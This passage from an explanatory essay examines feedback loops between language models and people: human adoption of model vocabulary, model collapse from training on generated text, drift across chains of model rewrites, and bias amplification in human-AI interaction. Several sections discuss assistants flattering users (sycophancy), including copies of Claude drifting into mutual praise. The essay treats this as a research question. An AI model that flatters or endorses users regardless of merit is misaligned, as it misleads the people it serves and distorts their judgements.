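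They also tested the effect directly on 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This is strong evidence that people adopt a chatbot's words, but it covers only a few minutes.

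By April 2026, however, when the podcast data end, "delve" was 15 per cent less common in science and technology podcasts than expected, though "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common than expected. Speakers may have started to avoid "delve" once it was known as a sign of AI writing. GPT-5 also uses it much less than earlier GPT models did. A self-reinforcing loop would have made newer models use the word more, unless OpenAI intervened, as Yakura and colleagues believe it did.

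News writing gives a broader but less controlled picture. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the real ones. He scored each word by

score = ln((m + 0.5) / (h + 0.5))

Here m is the number of model endings that contain the word, and h is the number of human endings that do. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 model endings and 16 human ones, a score of 5.75, which means the model used it about 314 times as often. Verbs with this meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

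Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024 they became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, including Persian, where they fell by 33 per cent. With 50 words per language, the average rise was 9.9 per cent. Juzek doesn't claim that AI caused the increase, because he could not control for changes in which news sites the collection included. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier study, found that almost all of 21 words ChatGPT overuses were already becoming more common before its release. Models may therefore speed up a change that people had begun.

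Models from different developers share only some of these overused words. Juzek ranked English words by how much each model overuses them. GPT-4.1 mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with a Claude Haiku model's but only 0.46 with a Gemini model's. If Google trained a later Gemini on news full of words that GPT overuses, the two families' vocabularies could converge, but Juzek did not test this.

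### Training on generated text

When developers train new models on text from older ones, variety can shrink even if nobody prefers the common answers. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains an unusual metaphor, and a developer draws 1,000 texts to train the next model. The chance that none of them contains the metaphor is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. A model that exactly matches a sample without the metaphor will never produce it, and neither will later models that exactly match only that model's output.

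If the metaphor does appear in the sample, it may appear two or three times and become more common for a while, but it can still be lost in any later generation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this simplified case, where each model learns only from the previous one, a single answer eventually remains.

The process favours no particular kind of answer. An answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so if 80 per cent of the original texts compare time to a river, that comparison has an 80 per cent chance of being the last one left. Averaged over many runs of the process, the share of flattering text would stay the same. Flattery would increase reliably only if something else favoured it, such as raters' preferences or users who publish the answers that please them most.

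Model collapse doesn't always make different developers' models more alike. If each developer trained only on its own models' output, the models could end up giving different answers, whereas if they all trained on the same web pages, their models would tend to lose the same rare answers.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea by training OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a replacement for every passage, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more text that the first model rated as highly probable, but also some strange text that the first model would never have produced. They also became worse at predicting the original articles. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

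That result doesn't isolate the effect of the human text, because these models also went through their training data ten times instead of five. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have reduced variety by itself.

Human text can restore lost answers and also limit a habit that every generation strengthens. Suppose each generation of models adds 1 percentage point of flattery to the average level in its training text. If all the text comes from the previous model, flattery rises by a point every generation. If 10 per cent is human text with a constant level of flattery (k = 0.9 in the earlier toy equation), flattery levels off at 10 points above the human level. With half human text, it levels off at 2 points above.

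However, human writing may not stay constant. Yakura and colleagues argue that people adopt models' words, so human writing is no longer an anchor for training that is independent of models. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) similarly argues that less frequent expressions in the world's languages could disappear from translations as later models train on the outputs of earlier ones, though this is a prediction, not a measurement.

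None of these experiments tracked whether confidence, warmth or flattery changed over several generations of training on published text. Shumailov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text. The studies of human language measured complexity and vocabulary, but a writer can use "meticulous" more often without becoming more certain or more flattering.

### Repetition without retraining

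A model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) stay the same during a conversation, but its earlier replies become part of its input and can change what it writes next. In Fortier and colleagues' test, example metaphors changed how often a base model chose the river. Flattering replies early in a chat could similarly make later flattery more likely.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of language models. They told six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text they received. Each output went to a fresh copy of the same model, for 50 steps. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

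They wanted to know whether texts with different starting points approached the same value, which they call an attractor. For each property they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the text's score towards I / (1 − s), and the strength of this attractor is 1 − |s|. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 on the positivity scale, which runs from −1 to 1, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after one chain and 0.34 after a second, and approaches 0.5 with further chains. The attractor's strength is 0.6.

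Toxicity quickly fell close to zero. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so looser instructions gave the models' own tendencies more influence. Those tendencies differed between models. On average, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model made texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, made them longer. Repetition can therefore enlarge a difference between models that is hardly visible in a single answer.

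The formula produces an attractor whenever the final texts keep only part of the differences between the initial texts, so it is less striking that every combination of model, task and property had one. Perez and colleagues checked the method by using the first 10 steps to predict the values after 50 steps, and judged by eye that the predictions were good.

Positivity, the property closest to warmth, ended higher when models continued or took inspiration from a text than when they rephrased it. The researchers also tested base versions of two model families, and in those families post-training made little difference to where positivity settled. A text can be positive without flattering anyone, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about sycophancy.

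Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude that drifted from philosophy towards spiritual themes and profuse gratitude, which resembles mutual praise. Two models with no task may behave differently from an assistant helping a user solve a problem. A user can change the subject or object to the praise, whereas a second copy of Claude is likely to return it.

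The experiments on sycophancy described earlier don't show whether an assistant becomes more flattering as a chat goes on. Huang and Zhang's test ended after one challenge from the user. Cheng and colleagues' live chats lasted eight rounds, but fixed instructions told the assistant whether to endorse the user's behaviour. A better test would make the same request at the start and end of long conversations, and include a control in which neutral replies replaced the assistant's earlier ones.

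### When people carry the bias

The user may also change during repeated contact with an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people first looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, which labelled 65 per cent of new sets "more sad".

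A new group of 50 people then did the task alone, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Next they judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. In this stage, they answered "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time before seeing its answer to each set. That figure rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last, so the participants had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

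A similar chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. The second group, who had seen the first group's answers, chose "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, and the third group's judgements hardly changed. The bias also grew less when participants thought the classifier was another person, with their rate of "more sad" answers reaching only 55.3 per cent in the last block.

The classifier amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. In an extreme version, Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad". The faces didn't help predict the labels, so the best guess was always "more sad", and the classifier gave that answer every time. When the labels were accurate except for a 3 per cent bias, the classifier's bias was also 3 per cent.

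A language model that learned the same random labels and sampled its answers at temperature 1 could reproduce the 53 per cent. Strong optimisation against a reward would bring its behaviour closer to the classifier's.

The influence can also improve people's judgments. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had affected them equally.

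Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the images showed White men. People who saw such images became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager.

### From a conversation to the next model

The drift within a conversation normally ends when the conversation does, because the next user gets the same model weights without the earlier replies. A memory feature can carry some of the drift into the same person's next chat. The drift reaches other people's assistants only if a developer trains a later model on the conversation, or on writing or ratings from that person that the conversation influenced.

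Glickman and Sharot's face experiment covers part of that second route, from people to an AI and then to new people, but they did not train another classifier on the new group's judgements. Cheng and colleagues found that people felt more certain of being in the right after talking to a flattering assistant, but did not test whether those people then rated other answers differently. If they came to prefer even stronger endorsement, their ratings could favour flattery more with each round. The loop would weaken if they grew tired of flattery, as users apparently did of "delve".

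The loop through published text lacks evidence at a different step, the training of new models. Sourati and colleagues measured how models change people's writing, and Yakura and colleagues measured how they change people's speech, but neither team trained a new model on the results. It is also unclear how much of a commercial model's training text came from earlier models or from people influenced by them.

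An open pipeline such as Olmo's would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one base model on web pages from before ChatGPT's release and another on an equal amount of newer text with the same topics and sources, then give both the same post-training. If the second assistant were more confident or agreeable, the newer text would be the likely cause, although the test would have to separate the effects of text written with AI from those of other changes in the web.

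Any such difference might be small compared with the changes developers make deliberately, such as those OpenAI made between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Post-training could just as easily remove a habit that a base model learned from the web, if the developer noticed it.
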